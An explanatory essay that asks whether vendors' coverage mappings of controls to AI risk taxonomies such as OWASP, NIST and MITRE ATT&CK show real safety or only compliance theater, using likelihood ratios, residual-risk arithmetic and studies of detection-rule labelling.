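# Coverage Mappings to AI Risk Taxonomies: Evidence of Safety or Compliance Theater?

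## What a coverage mapping is and when it counts as evidence

A coverage mapping is a table that links controls to the categories of a risk taxonomy or the items of a framework. A control is any technical or organizational measure meant to reduce a risk. A risk taxonomy is a list of named categories of what can go wrong, and a framework is a published set of controls, requirements or practices. Companies that sell safeguards for AI systems publish coverage mappings, usually to support a coverage claim, which is a statement that a control or product covers one category or a whole list. Some readers take these tables as a sign that a system is safe, while others see them as compliance theater, meaning activity that shows conformity to an audience without reducing the risk it refers to.

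Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* is a fairly careful example. Lakera sells software that screens the inputs and outputs of AI models. One row of its table is about "LLM09 Misinformation", the risk that a model produces false statements that look credible. The row lists the product's contribution as "Content Moderation and custom guardrails". (A guardrail is a control that checks or limits an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs.) Another column lists what the buyer still has to do, here "Grounding and verification in the application", which means tying the model's answers to source documents and checking them.

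That row gives a buyer mostly an inventory. It shows that the product has a moderation feature, that Lakera considers it relevant to misinformation, and that the buyer must do the fact-checking. It doesn't show how many false statements the feature stops or how many true ones it blocks by mistake. There is some reason to suspect that it stops few false statements. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, point out that fast, cheap filters catch hate speech and threats but can pass inaccurate medical or financial guidance, which contains no banned words. All three work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and they give no measurements, though their explanation is plausible. Custom guardrails might do better, depending on what the customer writes into them.

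Lakera's row doesn't give the control's effectiveness, which is the share of the relevant harm that the control prevents in actual use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a less demanding definition in its glossary, where *control effectiveness* measures whether a control contributes to reducing risk, with no mention of how much. Effectiveness determines residual risk, the expected harm that remains after the controls have acted. In an invented example, false answers would cost a company $100,000 a year without controls. Lakera's row would be the same for a control that prevents 80% of that harm, leaving a residual risk of $20,000, as for one that prevents 5%, leaving $95,000.

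It would read the same even if the control did nothing. In practice, people call a measure a control because of its purpose, before anyone knows whether it works, which is why the definition above includes "meant to". One definition of *control* in NIST's glossary, a "measure that is modifying risk", would exclude a measure that does nothing.

### Taxonomies, control catalogs and process frameworks

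Lakera's row links a risk to a product feature. Many mappings link other things, and the meaning of a row depends on the kinds of document its two entries come from.

Risk taxonomies name harms or attacks. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its ranked lists of software security flaws, maintains two for AI. On August 3, OWASP (2026) reissued its list for applications built on language models. Its top entry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. The list for agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps, dates from December 2025, and its first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goal (OWASP, 2025). MITRE ATLAS, run by the US research nonprofit MITRE, catalogs the tactics and techniques used to attack AI systems. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sorts harmful model responses into hazard categories such as violent crimes and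 hate.

These lists change, and Lakera's table still followed OWASP's 2025 edition in October 2026, two months after the new one came out. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency (an AI system with more power to act than its task needs) ranks third in the new edition, while Lakera's table has it sixth. The new edition also has a category called "hidden context exposure" and no longer has one called "system prompt leakage", which still has a row in Lakera's table.

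Control catalogs list measures. The best known is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which has 20 families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk management. Its latest release was in August 2025. NIST considers both the functionality of these controls, meaning the strength of the mechanism, and assurance, meaning confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is as safe as claimed. A strong mechanism therefore provides little assurance if nobody has checked it.

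Process frameworks describe how an organization should manage risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It defines a process rather than a fixed set of controls, as arc42's *NIST AI RMF* page notes. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 has six functions, which NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets similar ones for AI. Both ISO/IEC standards have an annex of controls, so they are partly catalogs. An organization can hire a certifier to audit it against either standard and issue an attestation, a formal statement that the organization has met the requirements.

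A link from a risk to a control is a claim that the control acts on that risk in practice. A crosswalk, a coverage mapping between two frameworks or taxonomies, is a claim about two texts. A link from a risk to a process function is weaker than either, since it means only that the organization's procedures have a place where somebody should deal with the risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list made for audits, links its governance category to the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 on AI policies and internal organization. An organization can satisfy those parts and still run a discriminatory model, although the taxonomy's reason for including them is that real systems often discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorts 53 threats into nine domains and maps the domains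 to NIST's AI framework and to ISO/IEC 42001. The stated benefit of that mapping is "auditable compliance documentation pathways", meaning better documentation. The paper also proposes using the taxonomy to help estimate financial losses, which would require data that no mapping contains.

NIST says that crosswalks from its own catalog give a "general indication" of coverage, that the analysis behind them can be subjective, and that readers should not "assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables". The target of a mapping can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI framework, and a revision is in progress. A vendor that had mapped its misinformation filter to those passages would lose the link, even though neither the filter nor the risk had changed.

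Vendors such as Lakera and Microsoft make mappings for buyers. In *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft claimed to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks. The organizations that own the risk lists also make mappings. OWASP (2026) expanded the links from its language-model list to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and CWE, a catalog of software weaknesses. It counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in 48 hours. In a NIST program, outside experts define links between documents, and NIST displays the links in one place.

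Compliance teams inside companies prepare mappings for auditors and certifiers. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes their usual product as risk registers, slide decks and hand-written reports with no connection to the code that trains the model. Regulators have begun to write their own tables. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, with a summary table that pairs each component with an illustrative risk. That table gives examiners a list of places to look, whereas a buyer reading a vendor's table is relying on one filled in by a party that wants to make a sale.

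### From security theater to compliance theater

The suspicion that such documents are a performance also arises outside AI. According to the magazine profile *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), computer-security specialist Bruce Schneier coined "security theater" in 2003 for measures that gave an impression of safety but accomplished little. The main target was airport screening after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

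Schneier first defined security theater by a measure's purpose and later by its effect. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) called it "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". The example was a maternity ward that put radio tags on newborns' ankles to prevent abduction. Schneier put that risk at 1 in 375,000 per baby, compared with a 1 in 145 chance of an American infant dying from any cause. Schneier thought the tags were mainly there to reassure mothers, and defended them as a cheap way to bring the mothers' exaggerated fear closer to the actual risk. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) was harsher, using the term for measures that make people feel safer "without doing anything to actually improve their security", such as guards who look at photo IDs in office lobbies. Compliance theater, as defined above, follows the 2009 definition because outsiders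 can test a measure's effect more easily than the motive behind it.

Cybersecurity professionals began using the term "compliance theater" nearly two decades ago, according to the International Compliance Association's *The theatre of compliance*, which applies the term to activities that demonstrate compliance "without necessarily achieving the outcomes" a regulation is meant to produce. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, uses the variant "cybersecurity theater" and considers the problem endemic. In the Center for Internet Security's *Is Your GRC Program Really Reducing Risk?* (2026), the center's security chief, Sean Atkinson, writes of "GRC theater", where GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance.

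Schneier's defense of the bracelets could also excuse a reassuring coverage mapping when buyers fear a product more than they should. When they already trust it too much, reassurance makes their judgment less accurate. A CNET column of April 2008, *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, added that if the real situation gets worse, people still feel safe and underestimate the threat. This could happen with any coverage mapping tied to last year's list of attacks.

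Security theater differs from fraud, although the same column called it "a kind of fraud". Fraud requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false and wants somebody to rely on. A vendor commits it by listing a feature that does not exist or by making up test results. Theater can happen without a lie, since every row of a mapping can be accurate and the person who wrote it can believe in the product. Nor does theater always deceive anyone present. The International Compliance Association describes executives who approve a statement about zero compliance risk because it sounds rigorous and protects them later, although everybody in the room knows that zero is impossible.

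A weak control still reduces risk, so it doesn't count as compliance theater by the definition used here. Help Net Security's *The compliance illusion* uses the term more loosely, applying it to a login system that requires a second confirmation on the user's phone but lets an attacker send requests until the tired user approves one. That confirmation still stops an attacker who has a stolen password but doesn't keep sending requests. A vendor who discloses that the control has limited effectiveness isn't engaging in theater. A table is misleading when it gives the same tick to a control that stops a tenth of attacks and one that stops nearly all of them.

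### The likelihood-ratio test

Lakera's misinformation row could therefore describe a good control, a weak one or a useless one, and a closer reading will not show which. A buyer can still ask how much the table's existence should change their opinion of the product. A mapping is evidence of safety only if safe systems are more likely than unsafe ones to have it.

Probability theory makes this exact. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of seeing it if the product is effective, divided by the probability of seeing it if the product is ineffective:

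likelihood ratio = P(observation | effective) ÷ P(observation | ineffective)

By Bayes' rule, the buyer multiplies the prior odds that the product is effective by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. To apply the test, the buyer first has to define "effective", for example as preventing at least half of the relevant harm.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 95% of effective products and 90% of ineffective ones come with a full coverage table, and that 90% of effective products and 20% of ineffective ones pass an independent test. The last column is for a buyer who initially thinks the product is as likely to be effective as ineffective.

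| The buyer observes | If effective | If ineffective | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the product is effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full table | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| No full table | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| A passed test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| A failed test | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

A full table raises the buyer's estimate only from 50% to 51%, while a missing table lowers it to 33%. On these numbers, a coverage mapping works as a weak filter, giving buyers some reason to be suspicious of vendors that lack one. It seldom flags a vendor, though, because more than nine in ten products have the table.

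The ratio is 1.06 for a table and 4.5 for a test because a vendor with a bad product can fill in a table more easily than it can pass a test. A table requires a list of risks and a list of features, which vendors of bad products also have, while passing a test requires a product that stops something. The ratio for a table can also change over time. If 40% of effective products and 10% of ineffective ones had tables (also invented figures), the ratio would be 4, nearly as high as the test's. Once buyers refuse to consider products without a table, the remaining vendors write one, and the ratio falls toward 1 even though no product has changed.

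More tables do not help much. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.06 each would together raise the buyer's estimate from 50% to about 63%, but mappings to ten frameworks are far from independent. OWASP supplies links from its list to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and CWE, so a vendor that has mapped its product to OWASP can produce most of the other tables by looking them up, and tables produced that way do not change the odds.

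A mapping with a ratio of 1 may still be useful for purposes other than judging safety. In its third column, Lakera tells buyers to build verification into the application, which is useful advice however well the moderation feature works. Lakera also concedes in its notes that it addresses communication between agents only indirectly, by inspecting messages that customers route through its software. Such an admission may be stronger evidence than a filled cell, because publishing it is against the vendor's interest. To assess the product itself, Burt and colleagues recommend that governance teams ask which risks the guardrails miss, how consistently they work, what evidence there is of that, and what happens when they fail. Answers that include test figures could separate good products from bad ones, because a vendor with a poor product could match the figures only by lying or by choosing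 an easy test.

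## How a mapping is made and what it leaves out

To make a coverage mapping, the mapper picks a source list, such as a product's features, and a target list, such as OWASP's risks. The mapper then reads each item, looks for related items on the other list, judges how they relate and records each match as a row. Somebody usually then counts the matched items and publishes a percentage.

The percentage depends partly on how finely the mapper divides the target. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) counts 1,196 individual controls in the 20 control families of NIST's SP 800-53. A product that matched only one control in each family could claim to cover all 20 families, or under 2% of the controls. NIST's guide, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), says that mapping to families is faster but generally less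 valuable to readers, and that mapping at the finest level can take more time than is practical.

Mappers often don't read every item separately. Farinha, a software-security consultant, linked 20 technical documents to a model with 75 security objectives. About half of the mapped items inherited their link from a parent item or section.

Judging whether a policy satisfies a control is harder than finding a policy related to it. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) distinguishes relevance from sufficiency. For example, a company policy that requires periodic reviews of who has access to a system is relevant to a control on access reviews, but if it doesn't specify who does the reviews or how often, part of the control is undocumented. A mapper who can only mark the control as covered or absent must choose between giving false assurance and causing needless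 rewriting.

If several controls relate to one category, the mapper also has to decide whether the category needs all of them or only one. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) calls the first rule strict and the second permissive. Under the permissive rule, a company with one of five linked controls gets the same result as a company with all five.

The same finished table can also give different coverage percentages, depending on what is counted. Farinha's 20 documents contain 3,247 items, excluding headings and context. About 76% of these items map to some part of the model. Counting only the links that Farinha rated as strong lowers the figure to 59%. Farinha marked all of the unmapped 24% as outside the model's scope, so excluding those items from the denominator would raise coverage to 100%.

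### NIST's method

Scarfone and colleagues complain that many mappings don't explain how the linked items are related. Their example is a row that connects some standard's "Identity Governance" control to the "Account Management" control in SP 800-53. The row doesn't show whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. To find out, a reader has to read both documents, which the mapping was supposed to make unnecessary.

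NIST's method adds three steps to a mapper's existing process. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of items it links, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. NIST recommends keeping only the strongest direct links, because including every tenuous one would make the mapping useless. The mapper then chooses a relationship style, and finally judges the pairs of items and records a reason for each link, preferably after other experts have reviewed a sample.

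NIST defines four styles of mapping. A "concept crosswalk" records only that two items are related. (In its broader sense, "crosswalk" also covers mappings that describe the relationship.) A supportive mapping records that one item helps to achieve another, and can add whether it is an example, a necessary part or a prerequisite. A structural mapping records the hierarchy inside a document, such as which controls belong to which family. A set theory mapping treats each item as a set of contents and uses one of five relations to describe how two sets relate. In the invented examples below, item B is always "Encrypt customer data and back it up".

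| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example of A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, perhaps in different words | Keep customer data encrypted and backed up |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | Encrypt customer data |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | Encrypt customer data, back it up and delete it after five years |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content that the other lacks | Encrypt customer data and delete it after five years |
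| No relationship | A and B have no content in common | Train staff to recognize phishing emails |

A plain tick doesn't show whether A is a subset or a superset of B. A company that does everything in B has also done A if A is a subset, but still has work to do if A is a superset.

The relation also depends on what the mapper compares. NIST allows three rationales: syntactic (the wording), semantic (the meaning) and functional (the result of carrying the items out). Two NIST frameworks have nearly identical items about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items intersect syntactically, but semantically they are equal if the two words mean the same thing in their documents, or one is a subset of the other if "users" is the narrower term. Two careful mappers can therefore correctly record different relations for the same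 pair.

This method was designed for comparing documents. Scarfone and colleagues say it provides no way to map a technology's components to known threats and countermeasures, which is close to what a vendor tries to do with a coverage mapping. None of the five set relations shows how much of a risk a control removes.

NIST publishes mappings to its own documents through the National Online Informative References program. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) explains that mappers can škore the strength of a link, but the score is optional and subjective, and NIST prescribes no method for calculating it. NIST checks that submissions follow the program's specification, but when an outside party maps a document that NIST doesn't own, NIST doesn't validate the links themselves. A mapping's presence in the catalog is therefore weak evidence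 that its links are right.

### Why links do not chain

A vendor that derives its NIST table from OWASP's links assumes that if A relates to B and B relates to C, then A relates to C, but this is false for overlapping items.

If A is the item from the table, "Encrypt customer data and delete it after five years", it intersects B, "Encrypt customer data and back it up", because both require encryption. B intersects C, "Back up customer data and test the backups every month", because both require backups. But A and C have no requirement in common, so a company could comply fully with A without having any backups.

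Some chains of mappings do hold. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. If A is a superset of B and B intersects C, then A must overlap with C and may contain all of it. A mapper can use these rules only if the relations are recorded and rest on the same rationale, but a table of ticks shows neither the type of relation nor the rationale behind it.

NIST's catalog has a tool that produces chained links. It takes two documents that both have links to a third, and lists the items from each that link to the same item in the third. Keller and colleagues call the results non-authoritative, a starting point for the user's own analysis. They write that an organization that has implemented one item hasn't necessarily implemented the other, even when the recorded relation is "equal". One reason is that the items can differ in level of detail. Their example is a control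 on authenticating users to a cryptographic module, which is one narrow part of a general outcome about managing identities and credentials. A control on issuing staff badges could be another part of that outcome, but implementing either control wouldn't help with the other.

Farinha's data show how often a chain leads to the right objective. NIST's framework for secure software development includes references from its tasks to items in other documents. Farinha had mapped that framework and several of those documents separately to the 75 objectives, so each reference could be used to check the chaining. If chaining worked, a task and the item it refers to would have the same main objective. They did in 42.8% of 138 pairs, compared with 8.7% when Farinha shuffled the items at random. Counting secondary objectives, 70.3% of the pairs had at least one objective in common, compared with 21.2%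 by chance. Chained links therefore match far more often than chance, but a vendor relying on them to find the main objective would be wrong more often than right. The true rate of agreement may be lower, since Farinha had used an earlier run of the same check to correct some of the mappings.

Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, used four methods to link attack techniques to defensive tasks in software supply chains. The techniques came from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of what attackers do in ordinary computer networks. One method used chains, such as the one from the technique "unsecured credentials" through two NIST documents to the task of using automated security scanners. The others were to ask a language model, to go through ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and to read 106 reports on real attacks. Together the four methods produced 4,458 different candidate links.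 Their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so any one method alone would have produced a very different table. The team had chosen the methods to complement each other, so it kept only the 251 links that at least three of them had found.

### How far AI risk taxonomies disagree

Cybersecurity frameworks describe a mature field, but lists of AI risks differ so much that whether a vendor has "full coverage" depends mainly on which list it chooses.

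*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published classifications of AI risk in a database at MIT. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. A product that covered every category on an average list would therefore cover only a third of the subdomains. The team excluded documents about a single category of risk or a single industry, so specialized lists don't explain the narrow coverage.

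The gaps are largest for newer concerns. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3%. The same word may also have different meanings in different lists. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and a filter that removes phone numbers from outputs helps only with the first.

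*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* compares fewer documents but records the quality of each match. It compares Eticas's eight public categories with 18 frameworks and marks the best match for each pair as close, weaker or absent. Bias and fairness has a close match in 12 of the frameworks, but agentic AI has one in only five. Three of those five were written for AI agents, including OWASP's list, and the other two are IBM's risk atlas and AIR 2024, an academic taxonomy. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI framework have only weaker matches for agentic AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none. A company that deploys agents could have a complete mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 that barely covers the risks specific to agents.

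Eticas attributes this to timing, since legislators and standards bodies finished most of their texts before agents were in wide use. The explanation is convincing for laws and standards, although Eticas sells audits and benefits if existing frameworks look incomplete. Eticas also seems to have missed at least one match. Its table shows none between the agentic category and the MIT repository, but the repository has a subdomain for risks from multiple agents that, like Eticas's category, mentions cascading failures among agents.

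A table like this omits any risk that is missing from the mapper's own list. Eticas therefore also checked in the other direction, looking in its own taxonomy for each of the 12 risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. It found direct coverage for seven, partial coverage for four, and none for intellectual property. Eticas reported that gap instead of stretching a loosely related category to fit. Lakera's buyers would learn more from this kind of check than from another row of features.

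Some disagreement comes from how the lists categorize risks. Eticas sorts them by what can go wrong, IBM by the stage of a system's life, a Chinese standards committee by where a risk originates, and the OECD by ethical principle. These differences make exact matches rare. Eticas's published entry on discrimination against protected groups has ten links to other frameworks, none of them exact, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an impact assessment, which is an activity rather than a harm. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) similarly argues that ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI framework and the EU AI Act differ in legal status, whom they govern and how they define risk, and that a crosswalk that ignores these differences can fail without anyone noticing.

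### How well people and language models agree

If two competent people would fill in a mapping differently, readers can't rely much on any one row. Few mappers have measured such disagreement. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would sort risks into their categories the same way, and one person both made and reviewed Farinha's mappings. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a crosswalk of AI rules for transport systems, had no independent check, though its team planned one.

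The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When Hamer and colleagues extended their mapping, two researchers independently judged 437 candidate links between attack techniques and tasks. They disagreed on 26, giving a kappa of 0.85. However, they worked on the same project and judged only links that at least two of the four methods had already suggested, which is easier than identifying links from scratch.

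Automated mapping is attractive because comparing long documents by hand is slow, but simple text matching produces poor mappings. In *AspisAI*, Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026) tried linking requirements that shared words and reached an F1 score of about 0.30. (F1 combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of right links that the method finds, and its maximum is 1.) Farinha used a small language model that measures how similar two passages are in meaning. In a spot check of 30 links, Farinha judged 63% of the model's links to objectives wrong, compared with 17% in a sample of manually reviewed links.

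Language models that read and judge the text do better, but results vary widely between set-ups. Saha and Shukla's system retrieves the relevant passages, then uses a model to judge whether they cover the control fully, partly or not at all. Over 1,007 controls, its F1 against the experts' judgments was 0.89 at one organization and 0.82 at the other. *ReCon* (2026) tested how well eight small models judged conformity with 93 ISO/IEC 27002 controls. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 52% to 75%, where guessing would score 50%. In Hamer and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as the researchers on 82% of 150 pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because most techniques and tasks are unrelated, so a program that always answered "no link" might also have scored well.

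The models in the last two tests were small or cheap, so the strongest current models would probably do better. But when two human experts disagree on whether coverage is full or partial, a model can match at most one of them, which limits what such a test can show.

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues let a language model propose links but accept only those that pass fixed checks, including consistency with NIST's published references. The checks catch invented links but could also reject a correct link that NIST hasn't published.

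High agreement figures can also be uninformative. Farinha earlier reported that 97% of 355 items linked by the similarity model agreed with an outside crosswalk. The measure counted an item as agreeing if any of its links fell in the same broad domain as any link of a matching item, and each item's links covered about half of the ten domains. Farinha later shuffled the pairs at random and got 97% again. On a stricter measure that required the same closest objective, agreement was 10%. Farinha withdrew the 97% figure as evidence.

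### The coverage ratio and residual risk

The percentage that a mapper publishes at the end is usually a coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = categories with at least one linked control ÷ all categories

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues linked 23 of their 26 requirements to a requirement in another standard, a ratio of 88.5%. When they compared seven of these links with NIST's published references, four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to different controls in the same family. Seven links are too few to estimate an error rate, but the example shows that a mapping can have a high ratio even when some of its links are doubtful. *UGAF-ITS* acknowledges that its coverage figure "counts mapped obligations, not mapping quality".

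The ratio can also rise because the mapping has improved, without any change in security. The first version of Hamer and colleagues' mapping covered 94 of ATT&CK's 203 techniques, or 46%. A year later the team reviewed more candidate links and added 79, which raised coverage to 136 techniques, or 67%.

A buyer cares more about residual risk, which for a list of categories is a sum:

residual risk = Σ Lᵢ × (1 − eᵢ)

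Here Lᵢ is the expected loss in category i without the product, and eᵢ is the product's effectiveness in that category, from 0 for a useless control to 1 for a perfect one. A category without a control has eᵢ = 0, so its whole expected loss remains.

In an invented example, a company expects to lose $100,000 a year across ten categories of risk. Product A has a control for each category, and each control prevents 20% of the loss in its category. Product B has controls for only four categories, but those four account for $70,000 of the expected loss, and the controls prevent 80% of that $70,000.

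| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with a control | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Coverage ratio | 100% | 40% |
| Loss remaining in categories with a control | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 70 × 0.2 = 14 |
| Loss remaining in categories without a control | 0 | 30 |
| Residual risk | 80 | 44 |

Product A has the better coverage mapping but leaves the company with almost twice as much loss as Product B. A's controls would have to prevent 56% of the loss in every category to match B. If the risk list divided each of the four categories that B covers into two, B's coverage ratio would rise from 40% to 57%, but its residual risk would stay at 44.

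The sum counts a loss twice if it belongs to two categories, and categories overlap in practice, as in the MIT repository. It also assumes that an attacker who fails in one category doesn't try another. If half of the 56 that B prevents occurred in the six unprotected categories instead, B would leave 72, which is still less than A leaves.

The larger problem is that risk taxonomies rarely include the numbers. The MIT repository, for example, doesn't record the likelihood or severity of its 1,725 risks. But rough estimates can be enough for a choice like this one. With the same effectiveness figures, B is better than A whenever its four categories account for more than 25 of the 100. Even if the loss were spread evenly over all ten categories, those four would account for 40, and B would leave 68.

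## What detection coverage of MITRE ATT&CK turned out to measure

Vendors of ordinary cybersecurity products also advertise the percentage of MITRE's ATT&CK catalog that their products cover. For a few of these products, researchers have been able to read the controls that the percentage is based on.

MITRE's *Get Started* page explains ATT&CK's three main levels. A tactic is the reason for an attacker's action, such as gaining higher privileges on a machine. A technique is how the attacker achieves that goal, for example by manipulating access tokens, the data Windows uses to determine what a user may do. A procedure is a specific implementation of a technique, such as the code in a particular piece of malware.

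Companies watch for attacks with products that log activity on their computers and search the logs for patterns, such as a certain program starting with certain options. Each search is called a detection rule, and any match raises an alert. Vendors label most of their rules with ATT&CK techniques, so an analyst who gets an alert can see what the attacker may be doing. The labels also give a coverage ratio, which here means the share of techniques with at least one rule.

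Buyers came to rely on this ratio. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate the products they had deployed. They also found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in advertisements. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, a self-assessment guide from the Western Australian government, calls for vendors to report detection coverage monthly.

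### Coverage in three commercial products

The University of Illinois team studied the detection rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as they stood in October 2022. It chose these products partly because most leading vendors hide their rules even from customers. It dropped rules that had no ATT&CK label or that the vendor had marked as deprecated or unfinished, and compared the rest with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK.

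| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with any rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Techniques with a rule of medium risk or higher | no risk scores | 43% | 42% |
| Techniques with a rule of high risk | no risk scores | 25% | 26% |
| Techniques with a rule of high severity | 46% | no severity scores | 26% |

A risk score combines the damage an attack could do with the likelihood that an alert is about a real attack. Analysts are less likely to investigate alerts from low-scoring rules. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, coverage falls by about half for Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black has no risk scores, and filtering its rules by severity instead lowers coverage by only nine points.

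Vendors assign these scores themselves, and a low-risk alert can still help somebody who is already investigating a machine, so neither 25% nor 52% is Splunk's true coverage. But a vendor that publishes only the higher number gives full credit for some rules that analysts may ignore.

The percentages also differ little between products. Elastic has about half as many rules as Splunk, but its coverage is only four percentage points lower, because a technique counts as covered once it has one rule. Carbon Black's 142 rules for one technique, running malicious code through trusted system programs, add no more to its coverage than a single rule would. The three vendors favor much the same techniques, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.74.

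Sigma, a free collection of rules from hundreds of contributors, had 2,195 labeled rules and covered 79% of the techniques. A buyer ranking the four by coverage would put it first, but Virkud and colleagues reported it separately because crowdsourced rules may not all go through the same quality control.

No commercial product had a rule for 53 of the techniques, or 28%. Three researchers read MITRE's description of each one, including its advice on detection, and inferred why vendors might have left it out. These were the most common reasons:

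| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known detection methods work badly | 21 | Malware that runs only in the environment it was built for |
| The target is a system other than the monitored computers | 13 | Compromised cloud servers |
| Detection depends on the customer's own software | 9 | Stolen application access tokens |
| MITRE's detection advice is vague | 9 | Data taken from configuration repositories |
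| The attacker acts on other organizations' platforms | 8 | Research on a company's social media |

A technique can have more than one reason. Rarer reasons included tampering with hardware and copying data from USB drives, and the researchers found no reason for two techniques. For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, MITRE says its own suggested detection doesn't work well.

A vendor could still raise its coverage by writing rules for such techniques. One of them is searching the victim's own website for useful information, and the suggested detection is to look for suspicious network traffic. That rule would flood customers with false alarms, so a product with higher coverage can be worse.

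### Different labels for the same behavior

Buyers can compare coverage between products only if vendors use the labels in the same way. To test whether they do, Virkud and colleagues looked for rules whose descriptions name a specific threat, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group. They found 37 threats that at least two of the products named. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels agreed completely for only one. Of the 296 labels involved, 37 matched.

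Some of these differences may arise because vendors detect different parts of a hacking group's attacks, not because they disagree. One vendor's rules may detect the group entering a network, while another's detect it stealing data. This may be why the three products' rules for the group FIN7 had 14 technique labels, with none in common.

That explanation fails for rules that search for the same behavior. One Elastic rule and one Splunk rule both raise an alert when somebody runs a standard Windows network utility with certain options. Splunk's rule just includes one more option. Elastic labeled its rule "Application Layer Protocol", under the command and control tactic, which covers how attackers send instructions to a machine they have broken into. Splunk labeled its rule "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol", under the exfiltration tactic, which covers stealing data.

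Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable, but an analyst could reach a different conclusion about the attacker's aim depending on the product. If these were the vendors' only rules for the two techniques, a coverage table would show each product with a gap that the other filled, although they catch almost the same events. A company that bought both would add a technique to its coverage table but detect very little more.

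Vendors don't always label their own rules consistently, either. Carbon Black has two rules for the NotPetya malware, and any event that triggers the narrower rule also triggers the broader one. The broader rule has an extra label, for credential theft.

Later work ran into similar problems. In *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), four language models linked techniques to network traffic datasets. The models sometimes split two against two, for example over whether web traffic belonged under Application Layer Protocol or a form of exfiltration. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) describes a rule that lacked a relevant label for brute-force password guessing.

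Some labels on Sigma rules are wrong. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) report in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that nobody systematically checks the labels against what the rules match. They found that a rule about failed access to a Windows service database was labeled "Application Window Discovery", an unrelated behavior.

### Replies from MITRE and the industry

MITRE acknowledges that labels vary. In *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues (2021) tell beginners that differences between analysts are normal and happen "all the time on the ATT&CK team". When Virkud and colleagues presented their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that varied labels may be harmless or even good, because evaluators should examine how a product detects an attack instead of relying on coverage.

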